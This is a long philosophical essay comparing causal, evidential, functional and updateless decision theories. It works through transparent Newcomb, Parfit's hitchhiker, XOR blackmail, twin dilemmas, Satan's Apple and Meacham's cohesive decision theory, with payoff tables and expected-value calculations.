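Evidential agents are in a more awkward position, because they do appeal to winnings when the box is opaque. In the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, the evidentialist Erica finds her large box empty, while Fred finds a million in his. She argues that they had different evidence and so faced different choices, which means that his riches don't show she was irrational. She thinks the comparison with Chloe, a causal agent, is fair in the opaque version, because there the two of them did face the same choice. Her position is consistent, but comparing only people who have seen the same thing already means judging from the posterior standpoint, so her reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that standpoint.

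### What exactly does the predictor forecast?

All these calculations depend on Drescher's wording. Suppose the predictor instead fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, with no mention of what she sees. Consider a contrary agent who takes both boxes if she sees the million and only the large one if it is empty. If the predictor predicts that she will take one box, it fills the large box, and she takes both. If it predicts that she will take both, it leaves the large box empty, and she takes one. Either prediction is wrong, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about her. Arbital concludes that no predictor could follow this rule for every possible agent.

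An agent with the opposite habit takes one box when she sees the million and both when she sees an empty box. The predictor can be perfectly accurate whether it gives her the million or nothing, so its rule doesn't determine which she gets.

Meacham deals with both agents by stipulation. The first stipulation bars anyone whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, which excludes the contrary agent but not causal or evidential agents. The second is that the predictor leaves the box empty when either prediction would come true. These stipulations are enough to show evidential agents ending up poor, which is Meacham's purpose. They suit an updateless agent less well, because she has to compare all four policies and the contrary agent's policy now has no value.

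The predictor's stinginess also changes which policy is best. An agent who takes the $1,000 only when the other box is empty now always finds it empty and gets $1,000, while always taking one box is still worth about $990,000. The updateless agent therefore takes one box even when she can see that it is empty, and she gets nothing on the rare occasions when the predictor has misjudged her. With a generous predictor, the first policy would be better, because either forecast would come true, so the predictor would always fill the box and the agent would get $1,000,000 every time.

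Drescher's rule avoids this problem without excluding any agent. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and every policy determines what that would be. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor usually leaves the large box empty, and she then takes only that box. The prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would have done if the box had been full.

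MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into the principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision. If the prediction depends on the act, their graph has an arrow from act to prediction. It also has an arrow from prediction to act, because she sees the boxes, so the two arrows form a cycle. Graphs of this kind can't contain cycles, because they assign probabilities by working from causes to effects. For the contrary agent, no set of probabilities fits both arrows, and for the agent with the opposite habit, more than one does. If the prediction depends on the rule, the arrows run from rule to prediction to act without forming a cycle, and any degree of accuracy is compatible with any behaviour.

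Even the purely statistical claim that 99% of people who take one box found it full is false in a population of contrary agents.

The principle allows other rules besides Drescher's. A predictor might fill the large box only for agents who would take one box whatever they saw. Always taking one box is then worth $990,000, and no other policy is worth more than $11,000, so an updateless agent again leaves the $1,000 even when the large box is empty. Schwarz says that causal agents also do better than functional agents when the large box is empty. That is true under this rule and Meacham's, but not under Drescher's, where a functional agent who sees an empty box also takes the $1,000.

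A drawback of Drescher's rule is that nobody can check many of the forecasts, because the predictor doesn't show the million to anyone it thinks would then take both boxes. In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box. Some people who saw an empty one have insisted that they would have done the same if it had been full, and nothing in the record shows that they're wrong.

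The best policy doesn't depend much on how accurate the predictor is. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is the better policy as long as the predictor fills the box even 0.2% more often for people who would leave it than for people who wouldn't. Suppose it fills the box for only 10% of the people who would leave the $1,000 and for 1% of those who would take it. Leaving the $1,000 only when the box is full is still worth $100,900 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

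Arbital's version also requires a predictor that can be wrong. If the predictor were infallible, an agent who saw the million and considered taking both boxes would be considering something impossible. An evidential agent couldn't calculate the expected utility of taking both, because conditioning on an act of probability zero is undefined.

Letting the forecast depend on the agent's rule has another odd consequence, because the predictor must then forecast everything the rule depends on. Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed that if the agent has until evening to choose, she can resolve to take one box only if the S&P 500 share index closes higher that day. She can then infer from a full box that the predictor expects a rise, and bet on it.

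Seeing a forecast can also create a link between act and outcome instead of removing one. Meacham discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A causal agent bets on the Yankees every time, whatever the forecast, and expects to finish $7 ahead.

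An evidential agent prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if she hears "you will win", and losing $1 to losing $2 if she hears "you will lose", so she always bets on the Red Sox and expects to finish $7 behind. Whether she wins depends on both her bet and the game, so once she knows she will win, her choice of bet becomes evidence about the game. An evidential agent who chose her policy before hearing any forecast would bet on the Yankees.

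Contrary agents cause the same trouble in this case. If someone bets on the Red Sox when told she will win and on the Yankees when told she will lose, then either forecast would be false whenever the Yankees are going to win the game. Meacham excludes this agent too. In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that the case is subtly incoherent.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

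A more realistic case goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent already knows that she is safe, so she would only learn from paying that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

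Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to taking one box in Transparent Newcomb. The payoffs bear them out almost completely. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which policy is best, so we can add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's:

| | Gets the ride or the million, gives up $1,000 | Gets the ride or the million, keeps $1,000 | Gets neither |
|---|---|---|---|
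| Hitchhiker | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| Hitchhiker, plus $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000, or $0 if she leaves it |

A policy of paying is worth −$10,990 and a policy of refusing is worth −$990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $990,010, the value of the best policy in Transparent Newcomb, and $11,000, the value of always taking both boxes there.

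The only mismatch is in the last column. Someone facing an empty box still has a choice to make, but someone the driver has left in the desert doesn't. The hitchhiker therefore has only two policies, so she can't be a contrary agent, and the driver's rule needs no repair. The driver can only ask what she would do in the city, which is Drescher's question.

The equivalence also requires that detecting a lie amounts to forecasting an act. The reference page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* has the driver ask questions such as "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" and watch the traveller's face as she answers. This tests what she now expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agents know what they would do on arrival, and for such agents detecting a lie and forecasting the act give the same result. But a traveller who sincerely expects to pay and then changes her mind in the city would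 pass 99% of the time. Her expected loss is $10,000, which is $990 less than that of someone who keeps her word. Drescher's predictor rules this out because it forecasts what she will do, not what she believes she will do.

Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker but take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing. Transparent Newcomb makes the abandoned $1,000 vivid, while Parfit's Hitchhiker makes death in the desert vivid, and refusing to pay also betrays someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions this sensitive to presentation.

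A kinder explanation is that the people who answer this way care about keeping promises. If breaking her word to her rescuer would bother the traveller more than losing $1,000, she should pay even if she updates on being safe, whereas taking the second box betrays nobody. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. A causal agent who cares about others, or who has enough pride, will refuse blackmailers and cooperate with her twin, but she will still take both transparent boxes. Treating dollars as utilities is supposed to rule out such motives, but readers probably don't set them aside when they picture the driver waiting at the cash machine.

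## Which disagreements belong to which question?

When two theories differ in both type of dependence and standpoint, comparing them can't show which difference matters. It is better to change one feature, keep the other, and see whether the choice changes. MacDermott and colleagues make this possible with a grid that crosses the three types of dependence with the two standpoints. Each of its six positions is a separate theory, which maximises its own version of expected utility:

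- EDT: E[U | act, observation]
- CDT: E[U | do(act), observation], on a graph of physical causes
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(act), observation], on a graph of logical dependence
- Updateless EDT: E[U | rule]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(rule)], on a graph of physical causes
- FDT: E[U | do(rule)], on a graph of logical dependence

The familiar names are a trap, because "EDT" and "CDT" stand for updateful theories and "FDT" stands for an updateless one.

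CDT and updateful FDT share a formula and differ only in the graph. When an updateful FDT agent supposes that it acts differently, it also supposes a change in the rule behind the act and in anything else that runs on the rule, such as a twin. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier account of updateful FDT, although Demski had said in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that it is "basically TDT".

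| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refuse | pay |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect | refuse | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refuse | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | pay | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | pay | refuse |
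| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | pay | refuse |

MacDermott and colleagues give the verdicts for the two Newcomb problems and the twin case. In one sentence they write that CDT agents take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, but their argument and table both imply that they take two. The verdicts on counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail come from applying their formulas. Updateless CDT takes one box in the Newcomb problems and pays in counterfactual mugging only if the agent's policy causes the prediction, and not everyone accepts that it does.

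### Changing one feature at a time

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, causal agents defect and the others cooperate. Updating makes no difference to these choices because the players observe nothing before they choose. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same holds for a twin version of any game in which each player makes a single choice without observing anything. Evaluating policies doesn't lead the causal agent to cooperate either, because intervening on her own policy doesn't change her twin's.

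In Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, the choice depends on whether a theory is updateless, whatever type of dependence it uses. An updateful causal agent who starts counting logical dependence still takes both transparent boxes and refuses to pay Omega. All the updateless theories recommend taking one box and paying.

Newcomb's original problem is the most famous of the five, but it separates the two questions poorly. Only CDT agents take both boxes. A CDT agent would take one box if it switched to evidential or logical dependence, or if it kept causal dependence but chose a policy from the prior standpoint.

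*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a stranger case with the same result. Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be, announces that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus. In either city, you get $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. On the mountain, you lose $1 if Death is elsewhere and gain $500 if he is there. Wherever Death is, either city is better for you than the mountain, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. An updateless CDT agent whose policy causes Death's prediction also climbs, so this case can't separate the two questions either.

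The Newcomb verdicts also depend on how the predictor works, which the usual story doesn't specify. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning. Evidential agents who know their own eye colour do the same, since taking one box would then give them no new evidence about the prediction.

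In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith asked whether an updateful evidential agent might take both boxes even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so that one-boxing would need updatelessness. Demski thought this depended on whether the predictor knows the agent better than she knows herself. If the predictor foresees her act better than she does, her act still gives her evidence about what is in the opaque box, and she takes only that box. If the predictor does no better than she does, she already has all the evidence her act could give her, and she learns to take both. The "one box" entry for EDT assumes a predictor who knows more about the agent than she knows about herself.

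### XOR blackmail

The last column of the table is the only one in which an evidential agent chooses differently from all the others. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she got a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all of this. The problem is called XOR blackmail because "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". On LessWrong's reference page about the *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the sender didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do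 anything if she refuses.

Suppose she is an EDT agent and has opened the letter. Exactly one of the two things must hold, so if she pays, there are no termites and she expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, there must be termites, and she expects to lose $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and by the same reasoning she would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

A CDT agent holding the same letter has some credence t that the house has termites, and paying can't change whether it does. Paying is worth −$1,000,000t − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000t, so she refuses. If she foresees that she will refuse, she concludes that the house has termites, but she doesn't think paying would get rid of them.

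Now take the prior standpoint, before any letter has come, and suppose that 1% of houses like hers have termites. There are only two policies to compare:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

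Her policy affects which houses get the letter and has no effect on which houses have termites. Being a payer means getting the letter when the house is sound and handing over $1,000 for nothing. Conditioning on the policy gives the same result as intervening on it, since a willingness to pay strange letters is no evidence about termites. All three updateless theories therefore refuse. (Levinstein and Soares make paying $1,000 worse rather than $990 worse, because their sums also charge a payer with termites, who would never have received the letter.)

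Suppose there are 100,000 payers and 100,000 refusers, and 1,000 people in each group have termites. The predictor writes to 99,000 payers, collecting $99 million, and to 1,000 refusers, collecting nothing. Among people who receive a letter, every payer has lost $1,000 and every refuser has lost $1,000,000. An updateful evidential agent compares only the people who receive a letter, so she pays.

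She would pay even if the predictor were sometimes wrong. If its forecasts are right 99% of the time, the chance of termites given the letter is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses. On average, paying costs her about $1,100 and refusing costs about $500,000. With these stakes, she would pay as long as the predictor were right a little more than 51% of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein published an earlier version, "Evidential Blackmail", in which the victim is an AI that trades shares. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million, and an honest researcher demands $100 million on the same terms. An evidential trader receives the researcher's message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses $100.2 million on average. A trader that refuses to pay loses $0.6 million on average.

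Levinstein and Soares conclude from XOR blackmail that EDT is "fatally flawed", because it treats a spurious correlation as a reason to act. Demski had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) points out that updateless EDT also solves it, so it gives people who plan to be updateless anyway no reason to prefer CDT. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) counts XOR blackmail against updating, not against evidential reasoning.

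Each of these verdicts is based on only one feature, but agents pay in XOR blackmail only if they both update and reason evidentially. CDT agents update and still refuse, and updateless EDT agents reason evidentially and still refuse. Newcomb's problem also depends on two features, since only CDT agents that update take both boxes, and they would take one if they either reasoned evidentially or were updateless. Because either change is enough in each problem, neither problem alone is a reason to choose one repair over the other.

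The entry for updateful FDT is the least certain in the table. MacDermott and colleagues say only that it and EDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail. The intuition is understandable, because the output of a decision function doesn't affect termites. But the result depends on whether the agent updates on the letter before or after she imagines different outputs. If she updates first, she holds her belief about termites fixed as she compares outputs. Paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so she refuses. If she imagines an output first and then updates on the letter, which is how the formula reads in Pearl's notation, she pays, as an EDT agent does. This is because a letter sent to someone whose function returns "pay" must have gone to a house without termites.

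CDT agents get the same answer in either order, because the letter depends on their disposition, not on the physical act they intervene on. As Arbital describes TDT, its agents update first and therefore refuse, but they also recalculate the contents of the transparent boxes and take only one. So "updateful FDT" is a family of theories that can give different answers to both problems.

### Is a third axis needed?

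In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant's three distinctions form a "2x2x2 cube". The third distinction is whether an agent thinks of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object. The cube has no separate place for logical dependence, which is what causal reasoning becomes when the agent intervenes on an algorithm that many bodies and predictors may run. A CDT agent who starts to think of herself as an algorithm follows TDT, and if she also stops updating, she follows FDT.

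The cube has eight positions and the grid has six, because MacDermott and colleagues merge the algorithm question into the type of dependence. That leaves one evidential theory for each standpoint instead of two.

Dai's UDT complicates this merger. Dai meant it to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, so it should coincide with updateless EDT. Yet the two seem to disagree about the smoking case, in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Statistics about smokers link smoking to the gene but give little evidence about what a particular calculation returns, so an agent who conditions only on the calculation's output may not treat smoking as evidence of the gene. MacDermott and colleagues reply that neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition, and they prefer to treat UDT's type of dependence as logical. Soares recalled, in remarks that Bensinger passed on in the exchange,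 that Dai didn't endorse the causal graphs in the FDT paper and wanted a form of conditioning under uncertainty about logical facts instead. If that can be made to work, it is a distinct theory, which fits in the cube but not in the grid.

Demski found the cube too coarse in another respect. Carlsmith had suggested that an agent who identifies with her algorithm evaluates algorithms instead of acts. Demski objected that nobody can change her whole algorithm, but she does control her policy. A person might also accept that she controls all her copies without ever thinking about policies. Such a person would get Newcomb's problem right and be baffled by Transparent Newcomb, a state that Demski thought had once been common on LessWrong. So Demski split the algorithm axis into three positions:

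- "I am my one instance": the agent evaluates the act of one body, and averages over the possibilities if she isn't sure which body is hers.
- "I am my instances": she evaluates an act as if every copy of her performed it.
- "I am my policy": she evaluates whole policies.

Combined with the other two axes, this gives a 3x2x2 scheme with twelve positions. Not all of them lead to different choices, as we saw in counterfactual mugging with agents who evaluate policies but still condition on what they see. The extra position is most useful for describing how people go wrong, or how a theory such as TDT can combine the view that agents control their policies with a recommendation not to pay Omega.

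Nick Beckstead, the other Open Philanthropy philosopher in the exchange, asked how an agent could tell which others "sufficiently resemble" her. How many extra votes should a voter credit herself with because similar people will vote as she does? A reader suggested testing this with a small election that has ten voters and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing a given candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. A vote for that candidate raises the probability of the 60% case from 50% to 60%. An evidential voter then expects 4.68 of the other nine to join her, compared with 4.32 if she votes the other way, so she counts 0.36 of an extra vote. A causal voter counts no extra votes. A logical voter has to know whether the others run her decision function, which the example doesn't specify.

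For real elections, Demski suggested asking how strongly one's decision correlates with other people's, and how much stronger the correlation would be if one set aside some of what one knows. But Demski expected the result to be small, because voters whose choice depends on decision theory are such a tiny group that each should mostly act as if she had one vote. This answer to the question about resemblance also involves the other two questions, since it relies on evidence and on setting aside knowledge.

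### What does the twin case compare?

If the third axis concerns what an agent is, the twin case may not be a contest between decision theories. CDT and FDT agents agree about the payoffs, and neither learns anything before choosing, so updating plays no part. The FDT agent cooperates because she counts her twin's choice as the output of her own algorithm, while the CDT agent defects because she counts it as someone else's act. On this view they differ about who is choosing, so they face different problems, and we can't tell which of them chooses better by comparing their winnings.

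A made-up theory, "genetic decision theory", holds that an agent is her genetic material, so identical twins are one agent. Under this theory identical twins should cooperate, and if both do, they get $1,000,000 each, while twins who follow causal decision theory get $1,000 each. Nobody would conclude from this that people are their genes. The argument is therefore that we should first settle what an agent is and then compare theories that share that answer. If agents are algorithms, the twins should cooperate even under a causal theory, which then differs from FDT only in whether it updates. If agents are physical objects, FDT becomes updateless CDT, which recommends defecting.

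One reply is that anyone can check that the genetic theory is wrong, because identical twins often choose differently. If one twin followed the genetic theory and the other followed CDT, the first would cooperate and get nothing. Two copies of a program always give the same output on the same input, so the algorithmic view has a claim to accuracy that the genetic view lacks. This accuracy is a good reason to prefer the algorithmic account of agents, and the winnings add nothing to it. But a causal agent can accept all of these facts. She can know that an exact copy of her is in the other room and will do whatever she does, and still decline to treat its act as an effect of hers.

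Facts about copies can change what even a causal agent should do. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person is conscious, and a person deciding can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. CDT then recommends one box. When the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns instead, Neal thinks that CDT and common sense recommend two. The causal agent has the same type of dependence and the same standpoint in both cases, but her choice differs because in the first she thinks she might be the simulation.

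Another reply accepts that theories need a common measure and tries to supply one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* criticizes authors, such as Levinstein and Soares, for ranking theories without saying what it means to perform well. It proposes a policy-maker's measure, which is the average utility a population would get if someone imposed a given theory on everybody, perhaps through education. The measure doesn't depend on how a theory reasons, so it applies equally to all of them. It also isn't designed to favour EDT. If agents' beliefs are correct, and a theory affects their welfare only through the acts it recommends, imposing CDT does at least as well as imposing EDT. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the predictor responds to the theory itself.

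The paper leaves interactions between agents for later work, but its measure is easy to apply to the twins. If everyone follows EDT or FDT, each twin gets $1,000,000, and if everyone follows CDT, each gets $1,000. This won't persuade a causal agent, because imposing a theory on everybody changes both twins at once. She would ask what happens when only one twin changes her theory, and on that measure defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. Choosing between the two measures is nearly the same as choosing between the theories. A tournament in which all the theories face a long series of problems has a similar weakness, since the winner depends on which problems come up and how often.

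The argument can also run in the other direction. Someone who is more confident that exact copies should cooperate than she is in any account of agents can treat cooperation as evidence for the algorithmic view. But as the table shows, an EDT agent who thinks of herself as a single physical object also cooperates with her twin, which weakens this argument. The twin case is evidence against combining causal decision theory with identifying with one body, so one can respond by giving up either.

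A better argument for the algorithmic view than one based on winnings starts from an AI that knows its own source code. Such an AI can ask what follows logically if that code returns a particular output, which gives "the consequences of my choice" a fairly definite meaning. By contrast, no agent could know every detail of itself as a physical system. But humans don't know their own source code either, so the argument applies poorly to them.

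*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the case for updatelessness also depends on a hidden claim about reality. In its example, a predictor blackmails an AI that has just been created and has had no time to commit itself to refusing. The predictor threatens only those it expects to pay. According to the post, refusing makes sense only if one of three claims is true: there are other real branches in which the AI receives no threat, the AI's refusal can bring it about that the threat never came, or the AI is the abstract computation that the prediction depends on. These claims support deciding from the prior standpoint. If the post is right, the question of whether to update won't be purely practical even after we settle what an agent is.

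In reply to the post, Dai said that UDT's assumptions had been explicit from the start, since the 2009 proposal suggested taking seriously the idea that every mathematical structure exists.

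## Can a causal theory be updateless?

The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether an updateless CDT agent takes one box, because it doesn't specify whether her policy causes the prediction. That depends on what the predictor examined and when, and on how early the standpoint is from which she evaluates policies. Academic philosophers came to updateless causal theories through a puzzle without a predictor.

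### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003; final version in *Mind*, 2004) describes puzzles in which an agent makes infinitely many choices that each look good but together ruin her. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

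Meacham retells the puzzle with numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Satan makes the first offer after a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he makes every offer within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and losing the Garden is worth −10.

Eve gains ½ by taking the first piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many others, she keeps the Garden either way, and if she takes infinitely many, she loses it either way. So she takes the first piece, and by the same reasoning she takes all the others, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and stopping after ten would have given her 1,023/1,024.

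Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve would have no trouble if she chose all her pieces at once, because she could see that many selections are better than the whole apple. But if she chooses one piece at a time, and is sure that no choice influences the later ones, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this more plausible, they imagine her decisions split among infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, one for each piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so if he wants what is best for Eve, he should tell her to take piece 37.

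Making a plan doesn't help either. If Eve plans to stop after a million pieces, she can change her mind when she gets there, and the next piece is still worth having. An evidential adviser might refuse his piece because refusing is evidence that similar advisers refuse theirs. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues don't count this as a reason.

Eve is safe if she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action. On the first offer she binds herself to taking a million pieces and no more, and this one choice causes all her later ones. The binding has to be perfect, because if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

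Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people in Eve's position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Updating doesn't harm Eve, because she learns nothing she didn't expect. She goes wrong because she evaluates one act at a time and treats her later choices as fixed. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern. The value of stopping after n pieces approaches 1 as n grows, but the value of never stopping is far below 1. Agents like Eve are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave them worse off, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

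### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalised this defence of Eve into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hadn't put it that way in print, but they confirmed in correspondence that this was their position.

Binding here means that, for every strategy Eve might follow, she has an extra act that leads directly to that strategy's outcome. Willpower alone wouldn't be enough, because a strong-willed agent who follows CDT carries out only the plans that CDT approves at every step.

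In Reed Richter's variant of the Death in Damascus story, a man starts out in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will end up in and is waiting there. In five hours, jackals will eat anyone still outside. Each step towards Aleppo makes the man more confident that Death is in Aleppo, so if he follows CDT he soon turns round. The same thing then happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, although he could have foreseen this and spent the time in a tavern. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. According to the Binding Principle, even these four wasted hours don't count against CDT.

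But the principle helps evidential agents more. They boast of winning more than causal agents in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and causal theorists reply that evidential agents end up poor in Transparent Newcomb and lose money betting on the Yankees and Red Sox. The principle excuses both failures, because an evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before she saw the money, and to betting on the Yankees before she heard a forecast.

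Being unable to bind herself doesn't excuse the causal agent's failure in Newcomb's problem. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she binds herself to can influence the forecast, so if she follows CDT she takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne are causal theorists, but their defence of standard decision theory turns out to favour the evidential side.

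Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defense of CDT, in which some philosophers appeal to "mixed acts" such as tossing a coin to decide. Suppose the man in the Damascus story can toss a coin that Death can't predict. He then has a 50% chance of surviving and no longer has a reason to keep changing his mind. But this doesn't tell us what a man without such a coin should do, because he faces a different problem. Omniscience would help too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

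It would also be fair to excuse standard decision theory in Eve's case if no theory could keep her in the Garden when she can't bind herself. Meacham therefore set out to construct one that could.

### Cohesive decision theory

A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A decision problem consists of her credences and utilities at the time and the acts available to her. Meacham scores each strategy, CS, by its cohesive expected utility:

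CoEU(CS) = sum over worlds w of ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in world w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the initial utility of that world. Cohesive decision theory requires her to perform the act that the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she had no way to bind herself.

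The colon stands for supposing something, either by conditioning, which gives evidential cohesive decision theory, or by imaging, which gives the causal version. Imaging, which comes from David Lewis, moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the most similar worlds where it is true.

Newcomb's problem shows how they differ. Suppose the agent initially thinks she is equally likely to follow a one-boxing or a two-boxing strategy, and the predictor is right 99% of the time:

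| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing strategy | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Two-boxing strategy | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Conditioning on the one-boxing strategy deletes the bottom row and rescales the top one, so the box is 99% likely to be full. The one-boxing strategy is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing strategy $11,000.

Imaging on the one-boxing strategy moves the bottom row's probability into the top row, and where it lands depends on which worlds are most similar. If her strategy can't affect the prediction, the most similar worlds have the same prediction, so each probability moves straight up and stays in its column. The box is then 50% likely to be full under either strategy, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If her strategy causes the prediction, 99% of the moved probability lands under "box full", bringing the total there to 49.5% + 49.5% = 99%, and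 one-boxing is again worth $990,000. Whether the causal formula favours one-boxing or two-boxing therefore depends on what her strategy can cause.

In the Garden, both versions let Eve stop but don't require her to. No finite strategy is best, because one more piece would always improve it, so Meacham allows any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1. If "close enough" means within a thousandth, taking ten pieces and stopping qualifies. Taking 11 pieces is also acceptable, as is taking 12, and so on, so if Eve kept switching to a longer strategy, she could take the whole apple without breaking the rule.

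Cohesive theories also assume that the agent will do what her strategy says, which is sometimes a bad assumption. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 5, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −20, and she is 90% sure that she would drink if she went. Going is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.5, so both standard theories recommend staying home. But the strategy "go and don't drink" is worth 5, so a cohesive agent goes to the bar.

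### Whose initial credences?

The formula needs a set of initial credences, and Meacham considers three candidates. The simplest is the first credences the agent actually had. But this choice seems arbitrary, since one could equally pick her last ones.

A more attractive candidate is her ur-priors, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone ought to have the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians think reasonable people can have different ones. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third candidate, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This turns cohesive theory into a kind of ideal observer theory, in which a person should do what an ideally rational being would have planned for her.

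The choice between initial credences and ur-priors matters for an agent who, in Meacham's example, knows from the start what is in both of Newcomb's boxes. An evidential agent in this position takes both boxes even if she can bind herself, because she has always known the contents and so committing to one box has never looked good. Her ur-priors leave out this knowledge, so with Drescher's predictor they favour a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full.

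Meacham also offers a version for agents who don't remember their first credences or whose tastes have changed:

CoEU2(CS) = sum over candidates c of cr(c) × [sum over worlds w of c(w : CS) × u(w)]

Each c is a set of credences the agent might have started with, cr(c) is her present credence that she did start with it, and u is her present utility function. This brings the rule closer to ordinary decision theory, because what she should do now depends only on her present credences, present utilities and available acts. Critics of cohesive theory still ask why she should base her choice on any credences other than her present ones, which is the general objection to deciding from the prior.

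### Does updateless CDT take one box?

MacDermott and colleagues say that an updateless causal agent takes one box, because in their graph the agent's decision rule causes the prediction. Meacham's causal agent takes both boxes, even though she can bind herself, because the prediction was made before she was born.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one box after birth does not change the prediction, so a causal agent still takes both boxes, unless she suspects that she might be the predictor's simulation of her.

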